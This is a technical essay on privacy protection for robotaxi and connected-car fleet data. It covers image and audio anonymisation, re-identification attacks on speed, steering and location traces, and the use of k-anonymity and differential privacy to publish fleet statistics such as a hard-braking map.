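The surroundings are harder to anonymize. Anyone who knows the street can recognize the junction from the shopfront in the 08:14 clip, even without coordinates. Buettner and colleagues warn that company names and phone numbers on vans can identify people. Their tool can find company names when a user adds the prompt "text". An operator can blur signs and house numbers, but must keep the road layout for the clip to be useful for training.

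### Speech and device codes

An engineer investigating a hard stop rarely needs the rider's voice. The operator can delete the recording of the rider's call and keep a short note of what the rider reported, without names. Altering the pitch of the voice protects the rider less, because the words remain and may include a name or address. From the outside microphones, the operator may need to keep only the time and direction of a siren.

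The operator then has to remove the VIN, fleet numbers, camera serial numbers and network addresses, which can appear in file headers as well as in the log. Some rules forbid the operator to store the VIN at all.

Tyre-pressure sensors are easy to overlook, but they broadcast a unique, unencrypted code that stays the same for very long periods. In *Can't Hide Your Stride*, Lizarribar, Scalingi and colleagues (2026) placed receivers, which cost as little as $100 each, along a road for ten weeks. They picked up signals from at least 20,000 cars and analysed data from 12 whose identity they had verified. The signals could reveal when a car was present, its type and weight, and its driving pattern.

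If a log includes the codes that a car broadcasts, they can identify the car as its VIN would. Deleting them from the log doesn't stop the car from broadcasting them, so someone with receivers at a few junctions could record when a particular car passed and look for the same times and places in a de-identified trace.

### Counting and checking the misses

The example fleet's 400 clips a day show 4,000 bystanders. If the detector misses 1% of them, 40 people stay recognisable every day, or 14,600 appearances a year. FM-Anonymize missed 2.9% of faces in its makers' footage. At that rate, about 115 people would stay recognisable every day.

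That calculation allows for only one possible miss per person, but the detector can miss a face in any frame of a video. A pedestrian in view for five seconds appears in 50 frames at ten frames a second. If the detector missed 1% of faces in each frame independently, the chance of at least one clear view would be 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%, which is 1,580 people a day. Real errors tend to repeat from one frame to the next, so the true number would be between 40 and 1,580. Software that tracks each person through the clip can help hide faces the detector misses in some frames, and Buettner and colleagues plan to add this to their tool.

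A small manual check can easily miss people who are still recognisable. If 1% of people are, a reviewer who looks at 100 has a 37% chance of finding none. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the reviewer must check about 300 people and find none who are recognisable. For a rate below 0.1%, the number is about 3,000, or three-quarters of the day's bystanders. Even these samples may be too small if the reviewer takes whole clips, because anonymisation can fail for everyone in a dark or rainy clip. It makes sense to sample night, rain and crowds separately.

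### People who see the recordings first

Reviewers see any identifying details the software missed, and labellers see all of them if the operator removes them only after labelling. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) and *BMD-45* (2026) describe two sets of traffic-camera images that were blurred only after people had labelled them. *BMD-45* explains that this kept the labels accurate for small objects. The choice is reasonable for accuracy, but it exposes the unblurred images to the labellers.

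Reuters reported in 2023, based on interviews with former employees, that groups of Tesla employees had shared videos and images from customers' cars on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. One video showed a naked man approaching a car, and another showed a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle. Tesla told customers that camera recordings were anonymous, but seven former employees said the program they used at work could show where a recording was made.

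In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 robot vacuum made recordings that iRobot sent to an outside contractor, Scale AI, for labelling. Gig workers in Venezuela posted images from the recordings in private online groups. *MIT Technology Review* obtained 15 of these screenshots in 2022, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot said that the robots had gone to employees and paid volunteers who had agreed to the recording, but agreeing to help train a vacuum cleaner does not imply consent to having the images shared on social media.

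Blurring the faces would have reduced the harm in both cases, but the pictures would still have been unfit to share, and a friend might still have recognised the bathroom. Limits on who can open and copy a recording are also needed.

Cleaning clips before labelling them is practical. FM-Anonymize takes about three seconds per frame on one high-end graphics card. At ten frames a second, the example fleet's clips contain 120,000 frames a day for each camera. Cleaning each camera's daily frames would take 100 hours of processing, or five cards running almost continuously. A single car saves a clip once every five days on average, and cleaning one camera's view of it would take 15 minutes. If the car had a comparable computer, it could do this at the depot before uploading anything.

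### Recovering a route from speed and steering

A log of how a car moved can show where it went, even without images, sound or coordinates. *Elastic Pathing* (Firner, Sugrim and colleagues, 2014) tested the claim of some US insurers that recording speed instead of location protected drivers' privacy. Its algorithm needs only a time-stamped record of speed, a road map and the starting point, which an insurer usually knows because it has the customer's home address.

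The algorithm adds up speed over time to get the distance travelled, then tries to match it to the roads leading from the starting point. A stop should fall at a junction, and a turn is possible only where the car was going slowly enough. When the speed record and the map disagree, the algorithm stretches or compresses the distance until they match, fixes the route at that point and adds the adjustment to the route's error. It keeps extending whichever route has the smallest error until one accounts for the whole trip.

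Elastic pathing placed the destination within 250 metres in 10% of 240 trips by seven volunteers, and within 500 metres in 20%. Gao, Firner and colleagues (2017), in *Transforming Speed Sequences into Road Rays on the Map with Elastic Pathing*, tested an improved version on 254 trips in New Jersey and 691 in Seattle. It came within 250 metres for 17% of the New Jersey trips and within 500 metres for 24%. In Seattle, the rates were 15.5% and 27.5%. These rates are modest for a single trip, although one residential starting point had over 10,000 possible paths within a mile. A commuter's repeated trips also give an attacker many attempts at the same destination.

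Steering data makes the attack much stronger. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CANTraj*, compared elastic pathing with five other published attacks and several methods of their own. They counted a route as recovered if at least 80% of it lay within 50 metres of the predicted path. Over five minutes from a known start, elastic pathing recovered 53% of routes in their main test group. One of their own methods, which was also given the car's initial heading, recovered 56% from speed alone and 87% from speed and steering.

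Coarsening the signals barely helped. Rounding the steering angle to the nearest 10 degrees changed the recovery rate by at most 1.3 percentage points. Even with speed rounded to steps of 18 kilometres an hour, the steering-based attacks still recovered more than 80% of routes without being retuned for the coarser data. Deleting the speed field may not help either. Pesé, Schauer and colleagues point out in *PRICAR* that an app can calculate speed from the gear and the engine's revolutions.

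These attacks become less accurate on longer trips. After 15 minutes, elastic pathing had a median error of 3.3 kilometres, compared with about 300 metres for the best method that used steering data. The attacks also depend heavily on knowing where the trip started. When Wang and colleagues gave two of the published attacks only a five-kilometre square around the starting point, both recovered almost no routes.

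The speed and steering data in an event clip pose little privacy risk by themselves, because they cover only 30 seconds from an unknown place. A log of a whole trip poses more risk, because an attacker may already know the home or depot where the trip started.

### Recognising the driver

Speed, pedal and steering signals can also show who was driving. Enev, Takakuwa and colleagues (2016), in *Automobile Driver Fingerprinting*, had 15 people drive the same 2009 saloon through parking-lot manoeuvres and around a 50-mile loop near Seattle. They trained software on 90% of each person's data and tested it on the remaining 10%. With all the sensors, the software identified every driver correctly. With the brake pedal alone, it was 87% accurate using about the first 15 minutes of road driving and 100% accurate using all the data. Using all the data, it was 87% accurate with steering alone and 31%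 accurate with the accelerator pedal alone.

The test data came from the same drives as the training data, which makes the task easier because the software may learn the traffic or the state of the car that day as well as the driver's habits. In *TEMPEST*, Musgrove, Powers and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested scored about 99% when they split recordings at random. When they instead trained on the first 80% of each drive and tested on the rest, their own model identified 92% of samples correctly among 45 truck drivers, while an older one fell to 33%.

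Recognising someone on a different drive was harder still. Among ten drivers in another dataset, the new model's accuracy was between 41% and 66%, depending on which drive the researchers held back for testing. This was well above the 10% expected by chance but well below the perfect score in the 2016 study. Enev and colleagues reached 91% in a similar check, but with only one driver.

Two or three people usually share a private car, so an attacker may only need to tell a few drivers apart. A log of how someone brakes could help show which of them was driving on a particular night. In a robotaxi, these signals could identify a remote operator who takes over the steering, especially if the company knows who was on shift.

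## Coarsening, cutting and aggregating traces

After removing personal details from a log's images and audio, the operator still has to decide how much of the trace to keep. The usual measures range from replacing the VIN with a code to publishing only counts. Stricter measures leave engineers less to learn from, and researchers have found ways around even those.

### Codes in place of identifiers

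Replacing a VIN or account number with a code barely hinders fleet learning, because engineers can still follow one car from trip to trip, for instance to spot a camera that is slowly going out of alignment. How much the code hides depends on how the operator makes it.

In 2014 New York City released records of 173 million taxi trips in response to a public records request. Each record gave the pickup and drop-off places and times, with codes in place of the driver's licence number and the taxi's medallion number, which is also displayed on its roof. The city had made the codes with a hash function, which cannot be run backwards but always turns the same input into the same string. *Risks of Not Understanding a One-Way Function* (Schneier, 2014) explains that anyone could therefore hash every valid number and compare the results with the released codes. The software engineer Vijay Pandurangan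 gives the example of 3A37, a medallion number whose format has only 26,000 possible values.

Pandurangan reversed the codes in less than two hours, according to Route Fifty's *How a Software Engineer Deanonymized Data on 173 Million NYC Taxi Trips* (2014). He warned that anyone could now work out drivers' gross income or infer where they lived (quoted in MetaFilter's *Taxis, Rainbows and Stars*, 2014).

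The city had not added a salt, a long random string, to each number before hashing it. A salt helps only if outsiders never learn it. Someone who had the example fleet's salt and a list of its 2,000 VINs could hash them all in a fraction of a second. It is safer to assign each car a random code and lock away or destroy the table that links codes to cars.

Even a random code links records if it stays the same. Chicago's public taxi data has a consistent code for each taxi. Todd W. Schneider points out that analysts can use this code to follow one taxi's sequence of trips, but an attacker can use it the same way.

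### Trimming trip ends and cutting traces

Trimming deletes the first and last stretch of each trip, which may reveal a home or workplace. It also removes the starting point that attacks on speed records need. If the example fleet deletes everything within 300 metres of the pickup and drop-off, a five-kilometre trip loses about 12% of its distance. The loss to fleet learning is larger, because the deleted stretches contain all the pulling over, door opening and merging back into traffic.

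Trimming by a fixed radius is also easy to reverse if a rider code links several trips. The trimmed traces all begin 300 metres from the same front door, in different directions, so their starting points lie on a circle, and three of them are enough to find its centre. With a random radius for each trip, the starting points no longer lie on one circle, but they still surround the home. Cutting each trace at the nearest main junction would be better, because many households share that junction.

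Cutting splits a trace into segments, each with a new code. It works only if the operator also deletes some data between segments. If all 2,000 cars are on the road, there are 20 per square kilometre. A car at 40 kilometres an hour covers 11 metres in a second, and a circle of that radius contains 0.008 other cars on average. So if one segment ends and another begins a second later within 11 metres, they almost certainly belong to the same car. After a one-minute gap, the circle has a radius of 670 metres and contains about 28 cars, although speed and heading would rule out many of them. Leaving a one-minute gap after every five minutes of driving deletes a sixth of the data.

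Longer gaps don't protect people with regular habits. In *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) rejoined day-long segments of phone users' traces by comparing how often each segment visited each mast. This worked because each person's distribution of visits was nearly the same from day to day and differed from other people's. In one of their datasets, people spent 83% of their time at their five most-used masts. Giving a private car a new code every morning would therefore do little to protect its owner. Daily codes would work better for a robotaxi, because its riders choose where it goes.

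Event clips from a robotaxi are already far apart in time, since each car in the example fleet saves one every five days on average. If the operator removes the rider and vehicle codes, little remains in the trace to link the clips to each other. Engineers can then no longer see that five faults came from one car, so they may want to look for such patterns before the operator removes the vehicle code.

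### Rounding place and time

When Volkswagen's data was exposed in 2024, rounding protected some drivers but not others. Cariad, the group's software company, had collected data from about 800,000 electric cars, which it said was to improve batteries and their software. According to heise online's *Stored in the cloud*, a copy of an application's memory was accessible and contained the access details for Cariad's cloud storage. A whistleblower alerted *Der Spiegel* and the Chaos Computer Club, a European association of hackers.

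In *Wir wissen, wo dein Auto steht*, the club's presentation of its findings, Flüpke and Kreil counted 807,357 affected cars. For 468,721 of them, the coordinates had six decimal places, a precision of about 10 centimetres. For the other 338,636, they had one decimal place, a precision of about 10 kilometres. Silicon UK's *Volkswagen Subsidiary Leak Exposes Personal, Location Data*, citing *Der Spiegel*, reports that the precise positions came from Volkswagen and Seat cars and the coarse ones from Audi and Skoda cars.

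The precise positions showed where people lived, worked and played tennis, and which cars stopped at a brothel or an intelligence agency. With positions coarsened to 10 kilometres, the example fleet's whole city would fit into a single cell. Flüpke and Kreil concluded that Volkswagen had forgotten to shorten the coordinates. Since coarse positions were enough for two of the group's brands, Volkswagen probably didn't need to know where the other brands' cars parked to within 10 centimetres to study their batteries.

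CarSifu's *Data leak at VW subsidiary affects 800,000 electric cars* reports Volkswagen's reply that the data was pseudonymised and that the club had identified customers only by getting past several security mechanisms and combining datasets. But the leak exposed those datasets together. One held more than 15 million entries matching VINs to user IDs, and another matched over 600,000 user IDs to names and email addresses. Cariad said it had never combined the data in a way that revealed individuals' movements, but an intruder could have done so.

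Rounding locations does little to protect privacy if the times stay exact. A trace rounded to 500-metre cells but recorded ten times a second still shows when the car crosses into the next cell. At 40 kilometres an hour the car moves 1.1 metres between readings, so each crossing places it within about a metre of the border, and only a few roads cross any given border. With one reading a minute, the crossing places it only within about 670 metres. An operator that rounds locations should therefore also keep fewer readings.

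Fleets upload continuously, so an attacker can combine a series of coarse positions. Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *Learning to Attack*, give the example of a tourist whose published region contains the Capitol. If the previous region contained the White House, the White House is a likely guess for the earlier stop. To test the idea, they hid each true position in a region of at least ten cells, most of them about 100 metres wide. They used a hidden Markov model, which infers a sequence of unseen states (the true cells) from what is visible (the regions). The model learns from everyone's traces which moves are likely, both forwards and backwards in time. A further step rewards guesses that would have produced regions like the published ones.

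The attack's average error was 22% to 31% lower than the error from picking a random cell in each region, across two sets of real traces and two synthetic ones. In the Geolife data from Beijing, the average error was 204 metres for the attack and 265 metres for random picking.

A random pick is a weak benchmark, however. Cui and colleagues drew each region around the true cell and then shifted it by two cells, so an attacker who always guessed the middle would have been off by two cells, or 199 metres in Geolife, slightly less than the model's error. Without the shift, the middle was always correct, yet the model still missed by 113 metres. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that combining releases is a powerful attack, and better evidence against drawing regions around the true position. A fixed grid avoids that mistake because the centre of a cell does not depend on where the car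 is within it. Cui and colleagues also suggest publishing time ranges instead of exact times, which would help with border crossings too.

### k-anonymity

A rounded record can still be unique. Data is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. To achieve this, the operator rounds more coarsely and deletes any records that still have too few matches. These six invented pickups are 3-anonymous by pickup time and area.

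| Actual pickup | Published pickup | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| 08:02, Mill Lane | 08:00–09:00, north | Station |
| 08:14, Park Road | 08:00–09:00, north | Hospital |
| 08:51, Hill Street | 08:00–09:00, north | Offices |
| 09:05, Dock Street | 09:00–10:00, south | Clinic |
| 09:20, Quay Road | 09:00–10:00, south | Clinic |
| 09:48, Bridge Street | 09:00–10:00, south | Clinic |

A neighbour who saw someone leave Park Road at 08:14 cannot tell which of the three northern trips that person took. But a neighbour who saw a passenger leave Quay Road learns that the passenger went to the clinic, because all three southern passengers did. A stricter rule, l-diversity, deals with this by requiring varied values within each group. K-anonymity also covers only the fields that the operator chose as quasi-identifiers. If the neighbour on Park Road knows that the passenger works at the hospital, the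 second row is unique again.

The example fleet could publish pickups this way. One-kilometre cells and one-hour slots give 2,400 bins a day, with an average of 16.7 trips each. If trips were evenly spread, more than 98% would share a bin with at least nine others. Adding the destination, also to the square kilometre, would leave 85% of trips alone in their bin, so the operator would do better to publish pickups and drop-offs in separate tables. To map the exposed cars, Flüpke and Kreil similarly grouped the positions into clusters of at least five vehicles and plotted random points from each cluster instead of real positions.

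For a long trace, k-anonymity is much harder to achieve, because any point on it may be the one that an attacker knows.

### The disguised grid of YJMob100K

The YJMob100K dataset contains 75 days of location records from 100,000 Japanese phone users. Its publishers replaced users' identities with codes and their locations with 500-metre grid cells, and withheld the grid's position and the start date. In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2026) recovered both the position and the date.

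To find the city, Mishra and colleagues counted the records in each cell to make a density map of 200 by 200 cells, which they divided into 25 large blocks. They flipped and rotated the map into eight orientations and compared each with public population maps of Japan's ten largest cities. Nagoya matched almost perfectly after one flip and a quarter turn. Gergő Pintér had already pointed to Nagoya in 2024, but Mishra and colleagues went further by shifting the grid in small steps until the match stopped improving, which gave the real coordinates of every cell. They describe the result as accurate to the metre, but that can only apply to the grid, because each person's position is still a 500-metre cell, which may contain many homes.

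To find the dates, they grouped the days by how activity rose and fell in ten busy residential cells. Commuting peaks distinguished working days from days off, and the weekly rhythm showed that the first day was a Sunday. Five other days off fell on weekdays. Only one stretch of the Japanese holiday calendar between 2015 and 2024 fitted all five. It began on 15 September 2019, and the one Tuesday among the five was a holiday for the emperor's enthronement. The quietest day in those residential cells was 12 October, when Typhoon Hagibis made landfall, and the largest peak at an exhibition centre coincided with the Nagoya Motor Show.

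With the map and calendar restored, an attacker can search the data for anything they know about a real place and date. Home and workplace cells together singled out about 68% of users, and adding one more regularly visited place raised that to 91%. About 2,000 people had each visited a cell that nobody else in the data entered. Mishra and colleagues did not name anyone, and reported their findings to the publishers and the Japanese data protection authority.

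They then tested three ways of protecting the positions. Geo-indistinguishability moves each point by a random distance, so that nearby places are about equally likely to have produced the moved point. Randomised response reports the true cell with a set probability and otherwise a random one. A smaller value of its parameter epsilon (ε) gives stronger protection. The last method shuffles the cells separately for each user to destroy the geography.

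| Method | What an attacker could still find | What happened to usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Geo-indistinguishability, 1 km radius | Nagoya, clearly; homes, with a larger but limited error | The broad pattern of density survived |
| Randomised response, ε of 2 or less | Far fewer homes and workplaces | Population estimates became badly distorted |
| Randomised response, ε of 6 or more | Nearly as many homes and workplaces as before | Most of the population pattern survived |
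| Shuffled cells | Nagoya as the best of ten matches; homes and workplaces only with large errors | Almost nothing usable remained |

Adding noise to each point separately fails to hide locations because people return to the same places. If each of 75 nights at home produces a point about a kilometre off in a random direction, the average of those points will be about 115 metres off. Randomised response has the same weakness. On a grid of 40,000 cells with an ε of 6, only about 1% of reports would be true, but these would accumulate in the home cell while the false reports scatter over the whole grid.

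The result for shuffled cells is less convincing. The correlation with Nagoya dropped to 40%, a little over 10 percentage points ahead of the next city. With only 25 blocks to compare, the correlation between unrelated maps would often be 20 points away from zero by chance.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that no setting both protects people and keeps the data useful. Their tests support this for methods that alter each point separately. They did not test synthetic traces, or noise that an operator adds to totals after collecting the exact data.

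### Publishing only counts

Xu and colleagues rebuilt individual traces from tables that recorded only how many people were in each cell at each time. They took two datasets from a large Chinese city, one from a mobile network with 100,000 users and one from a phone app with 15,500, and reduced both to the number of people at each location every half-hour.

Their attack treats each count as a set of unnamed people and works out who moved where. It assumes that people stay put at night and keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction by day. An algorithm then matches everyone in one half-hour to an available place in the next, keeping the total distance between predicted and matched places as small as possible. The attack joins the days by comparing people's routines. It placed people correctly 91% of the time in the app data and 73% in the network data. The two most-visited places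 were enough to distinguish over 95% of the recovered traces.

Coarser counts from the mobile network made the attack more accurate, probably because people's movements look more regular and predictable in less detail.

| Counts released | Positions recovered correctly | Recovered traces unique by top two places |
|---|---|---|
| By antenna sector, every half-hour | 73% | 95% |
| By district, every half-hour | 89% | 62% |
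| By antenna sector, every three hours | 82% | 98% |

Only larger areas made the traces less distinctive. A recovered trace also reveals less when the areas are whole districts, so an operator that publishes counts should enlarge the areas before lengthening the time slots.

The accuracy figures are probably too high for real data. The network's users had an average of 261 records for the 336 half-hours in a week, so at least 22% of the slots were empty. Xu and colleagues filled the gaps with straight lines between known positions, and their attack also assumes straight-line movement by day. In *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the attack and ran it on public data from Beijing and from taxis in Porto. They confirmed that counts leak traces, but judged that the original accuracy claims may have been too ambitious. Their improvements to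 the attack raised accuracy by up to 16%.

According to D'Silva and colleagues, the attack also requires complete counts that cover the same people at every step. Robotaxi pickup counts don't meet this requirement, because a rider is counted in one time slot and not in the next. Counts of all 2,000 cars by cell would meet it, but the attack would then recover the movements of cars rather than riders. The assumption that nights are quiet also fits taxis poorly, since about 18% of the Porto trips began between midnight and 6 a.m. Owners of private cars are much more exposed, because their cars move as regularly as their phones.

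An attacker with only aggregate counts may still be able to tell whether they include a given person's data. This is called membership inference. In *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017) trained software to distinguish counts that include a target from counts that do not. They found a serious threat in two mobility datasets, but success varied with the attacker's prior knowledge, the number of people counted and the period covered. Membership inference matters when belonging to the group is sensitive. If the example fleet published hourly counts of riders who had reported an injury, showing that a colleague was included would reveal that the colleague had reported one.

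One version of the attack assumes that the attacker has seen many earlier counts and knows whether the target was in each. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (2024) calls this unrealistic, because the attacker would need hundreds of labelled counts and nobody has reason to publish the labels. It proposes an attack that needs no prior knowledge of the target's movements. This attack does assume that the attacker knows where the counted areas are, but a useful published map usually shows them. In a small group, one person changes the count more, but the attacker finds it harder to estimate what the count would be without that person.

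### What fleets can learn from coarse data

Defenders of coarse data can reply that these researchers had whole datasets and as much time as they wanted. A contractor who sees only monthly totals on the operator's own server, under a contract that forbids re-identification, has far less material and more to lose. This is a good argument for sharing coarse data with a known recipient, but a weaker one for keeping detailed data in storage, because the contract would not bind someone who stole it. In the Volkswagen case, Audi and Skoda drivers had some protection because their coordinates were already stored with fewer digits.

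Many fleet tasks need only totals or averages. An operator can predict demand from pickups per square kilometre and hour, and congestion from average speeds on each road. A hazard map needs only the number of hard stops at each junction. The example fleet records an average of 0.4 clips per junction a day, which is too few to reveal much, but that adds up to about 12 a month. If one junction has 30 in a month, chance is very unlikely to be the reason. Rannenberg and colleagues describe a similar use in which cars report rain and brightness, and an electricity grid operator receives only the totals for each area. They found no single technique that suits every use.

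Reconstructing a near miss requires more precise data, because errors of less than a metre can change the result. Fang and colleagues simulated a robot that predicts collisions from pedestrians' tracks, recorded about twelve times a second. With raw sensor data, the robot missed 10.5% of conflicts. Adding random errors of up to 20 centimetres made little difference, but errors of 70 centimetres raised the share missed to 27.6%, and errors of one metre raised it to 37.1%. Adding more of the noise where the sensors were most accurate gave better privacy for the same number of missed conflicts, but the errors still had to stay well under a metre for the data to be useful. A 500-metre cell is therefore too coarse for this purpose, and so is one reading a second, because a car in city traffic can travel 11 metres in that time.

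The engineer, though, needs the 08:14 clip for the distance between the car and the pedestrian, not the name of the street. The operator can measure positions from the car's starting point and time from the start of the clip, then delete the coordinates and the date. YJMob100K uses the same approach on a larger scale. A thirty-second clip gives an attacker much less to match than 75 days of a whole city's movements, but its lanes and kerbs still show the shape of a real junction, and the city has only 1,000 junctions. Someone with a detailed road map could probably find the right one, so the operator should still restrict access to the clip.

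## Publishing fleet statistics with differential privacy

An operator can add random noise to counts before publishing them, so that nobody can be confident that a particular person's records are included. Differential privacy is the usual standard for deciding how much noise is enough. It guarantees that a published result would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. Because the noise is added to the totals, the operator doesn't have to distort each position separately, which is what the methods tested on the Nagoya phone data did.

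### The definition

Imagine two copies of the example fleet's records, identical except that one includes a certain commuter's data and the other does not. Call them D₁ and D₂, and let M be the calculation, including its noise, that turns the records into a published result. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

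Epsilon (ε) limits how much including one person's data, such as the commuter's, can raise or lower the chance of any result.

Differential privacy also limits what a colleague could learn about the commuter. If the colleague initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the commuter's data is included, seeing the result can raise that probability to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

| Epsilon | Largest ratio between the two probabilities | Highest level a 50% suspicion can reach |
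|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2.64 | 14 | 93% |
| 8.6 | 5,400 | 99.98% |

These are upper limits, and a real attacker may learn much less. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports a consensus that an epsilon of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many organisations use values between 1 and 20, but experiments have shown that values near the top of that range do not always protect people.

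The limit holds whatever the colleague already knows and whatever other data appears later. With differential privacy, the operator therefore doesn't have to guess which fields an attacker might know, as they would with k-anonymity.

People can still draw conclusions about individuals from general patterns in differentially private statistics. If published figures show that nearly everyone who leaves a certain street at six in the morning goes to the hospital, a neighbour can guess that a passenger who leaves then is going there too. The neighbour could make the same guess if that passenger's trips were missing from the data, so differential privacy does not prevent it.

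### Adding noise to a count

The noise has to hide the most that one person's data could change the result, which is called the calculation's sensitivity, Δ. The Laplace mechanism, a common method for counts, draws the noise from a distribution in which values near zero are the most likely and large values are rare but possible. The distribution has a scale of b = Δ/ε and a standard deviation of √2 × b.

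Suppose the operator of the example fleet publishes the number of trips for one day and wants to hide any single trip, with an epsilon of 1. One trip changes the count by one, so Δ is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Noise of this size makes no practical difference to a total of 40,000, but it would make a count of two almost meaningless.

Each further statistic about the same people reveals a little more about them, so the statistics' epsilons add up. If the operator publishes three tables of the same hard stops, by junction, by hour and by software version, each with an epsilon of 1, the total is at most 3. To keep the total at 1, the operator would have to triple the noise in each table.

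When reporting periods overlap, epsilon also has to be counted once for each report that includes the same record. LinkedIn's monthly hiring reports each cover three months, so a single job change appears in three of them. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, on the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines's blog, therefore gives an epsilon for these reports that is three times the one in LinkedIn's paper. Rounding the published figures or adding them together uses up no more epsilon, because it doesn't involve the original records.

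### The example fleet's map of hard braking

Crashes are rare, so traffic researchers look for more frequent signs of danger. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) proposes using hard braking as a sign of danger on individual stretches of road. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a strong correlation between hard braking and 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight junctions with traffic lights. A map of hard braking could therefore help a city decide which junctions to fix first.

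Suppose all 400 of the example fleet's daily events are hard stops at junctions. The operator counts at most one per trip and publishes a daily map that protects each trip with an epsilon of 1. The noise again has a standard deviation of about 1.4, but the average junction has only 0.4 events a day. On a typical day, about 670 of the 1,000 junctions have no events. After the operator adds noise and rounds, about 200 of the empty junctions appear to have at least one event, and nearly 90 of the 330 junctions that did have events appear to have none.

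The operator can't leave junctions with no events off the map because, as Near and Darais explain, a missing entry would reveal an exact count of zero. The map therefore needs a noisy figure for all 1,000 junctions. Some of these figures will be negative. Replacing them with zero doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but it biases the results upwards. In this map, it would raise the city's average daily total from 400 to about 790.

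Waiting 90 days solves most of these problems. The average junction then has 36 events, and releasing the total once needs no more noise than a daily release. Chance alone makes the count at an average junction vary by about six, so the 1.4 added by the noise makes little difference. The operator could also publish separate counts by distance from the stop line. The study of eight junctions found that hard braking more than 400 feet (about 120 metres) before the line was strongly linked to crashes. If half the events happen that far back, each junction would have two counts of about 18, with the same noise in each.

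Adding up 90 daily maps gives a noisier result than publishing one map for the whole 90 days. Each trip appears in only one daily map, so the epsilon for any single trip is still 1. But each map has its own noise, and the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 13. It is better to decide how often the figures are needed before publishing any.

### Protecting a rider instead of a trip

Epsilon means little without the unit of privacy, which is the amount of data the guarantee protects. The unit can be one event, one trip, one person's day or everything about one person. Near and Darais consider the choice of unit more important in many ways than epsilon itself. *The Local Model*, a guide from the open-source privacy software project OpenDP, gives an example with taxi trips. If a person might take up to ten trips, hiding one trip takes a tenth of the noise needed to hide all of that person's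 trips.

The same happens with the braking map. To hide a rider who may appear in up to ten events, the operator has to set the sensitivity to 10, which raises the standard deviation of the noise from 1.4 to 14. About 16 ordinary junctions would then appear to have at least twice the average number of hard stops over 90 days. With the smaller noise, almost certainly none would.

However, this map doesn't need a limit as high as ten events per rider. A commuter in the example fleet is in about five clips a year, or 1.2 in 90 days. If the operator counted at most three events per rider, it would lose only about 4% of a commuter's events, and the standard deviation would fall to 4.2. The map would then be useful for finding bad junctions and would still hide everything any one rider contributed.

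Privacy limits that reset every day give much weaker protection. Suppose the operator publishes daily pickup counts for each 500-metre cell, adding enough noise to protect any single trip with an epsilon of 1. The noise hides a commuter's pickup on any one morning. But over 250 working days, the commuter adds 250 pickups to the same cell, while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only 22. An attacker with a good estimate of the cell's other pickups, perhaps from the year before the commuter moved in, could detect the extra 250.

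Some organisations protect most people fully and the most active ones less. Facebook chose the noise for a dataset of shared web links so that 99% of users would have a certain level of protection for each type of action. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* points out that adding inactive users to such a dataset moves more of the active ones into the least protected 1%. In a robotaxi fleet, daily riders would have the weakest protection, although their trips reveal the most about them.

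None of these limits works for pedestrians. The operator can use rider codes to count events per rider, but to count events per pedestrian it would have to recognise each pedestrian across clips. The map hides any pedestrian who appears in one event, but someone who crosses the same bad junction every morning may appear in several, and the guarantee for that person is weaker by an unknown amount.

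### Why a single grave event stays hidden

Collecting data for longer makes frequent events easier to see, but a fatal collision still adds only one to the count. If the example fleet published a separate map of fatal collisions with an epsilon of 1 and one trip as the unit, the noise would make about 300 of the junctions without a collision appear to have at least one. Giving a fatal collision a weight of 100 wouldn't help, because the sensitivity would also rise to 100.

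Raising epsilon to 10 would make the collision visible, with only about three false collisions elsewhere. But some results could then be 22,000 times as likely with the trip in the data as without it, which is hardly a privacy guarantee. A better algorithm can't solve this problem, because hiding any single trip includes hiding a collision on that trip, so engineers have to study such an event in the clip itself.

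Maps can also leave out extreme events for reasons other than privacy. *Proactive Road Safety Intervention in Australia* (2026) used braking and other data from more than 700,000 vehicles but removed the top 1% of events by g-force because extreme readings might come from faulty devices.

### What organisations have released

The US Census Bureau made the first real use of differential privacy in 2008, in OnTheMap, a tool that shows where Americans live and work. Google and Facebook later used the method for statistics about people's movements, partly to help track the Covid-19 pandemic. The figures in this table come from Desfontaines, except the epsilon for the census, which is converted from the bureau's own measure.

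| Release | What it shows | Unit | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnTheMap | Where US workers live and work | One person | 8.6 |
| Google Community Mobility Reports | Changes in visits to workplaces and public places, and in time at home | One user's day | 2.64 |
| Facebook Movement Range Maps | How much people move, and how many stay at home | One user's day | 2 |
| Google Environmental Insights Explorer | Travel by mode of transport | One user's week | 2 |
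| Google trip data for researchers | Trips between areas of about 1.3 square kilometres | Whether one user made a particular journey in a particular week | 0.66 |
| 2020 US census, redistricting data | Population counts for drawing electoral districts | One person | About 13.6 |

Sorting the table by epsilon would be misleading because the values cover different amounts of a person's data. OnTheMap's epsilon of 8.6 covers everything about a person in the release, while the Community Mobility Reports' 0.44 covers a single statistic, and each person could contribute to six a day. That adds up to 2.64 a day, or 964 over a year. A more precise method of adding gives about 310 for the year, but neither total sets a meaningful limit on what the reports could reveal about a person's habits over that time.

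Even for a single month, neither of two processes may be clearly more private. Desfontaines compares a process that protects each user's day with an epsilon of 0.2 and another that protects each user's month with an epsilon of 3. The first protects any one day better, but its epsilons add up to 6 over 30 days, so the second protects the month better.

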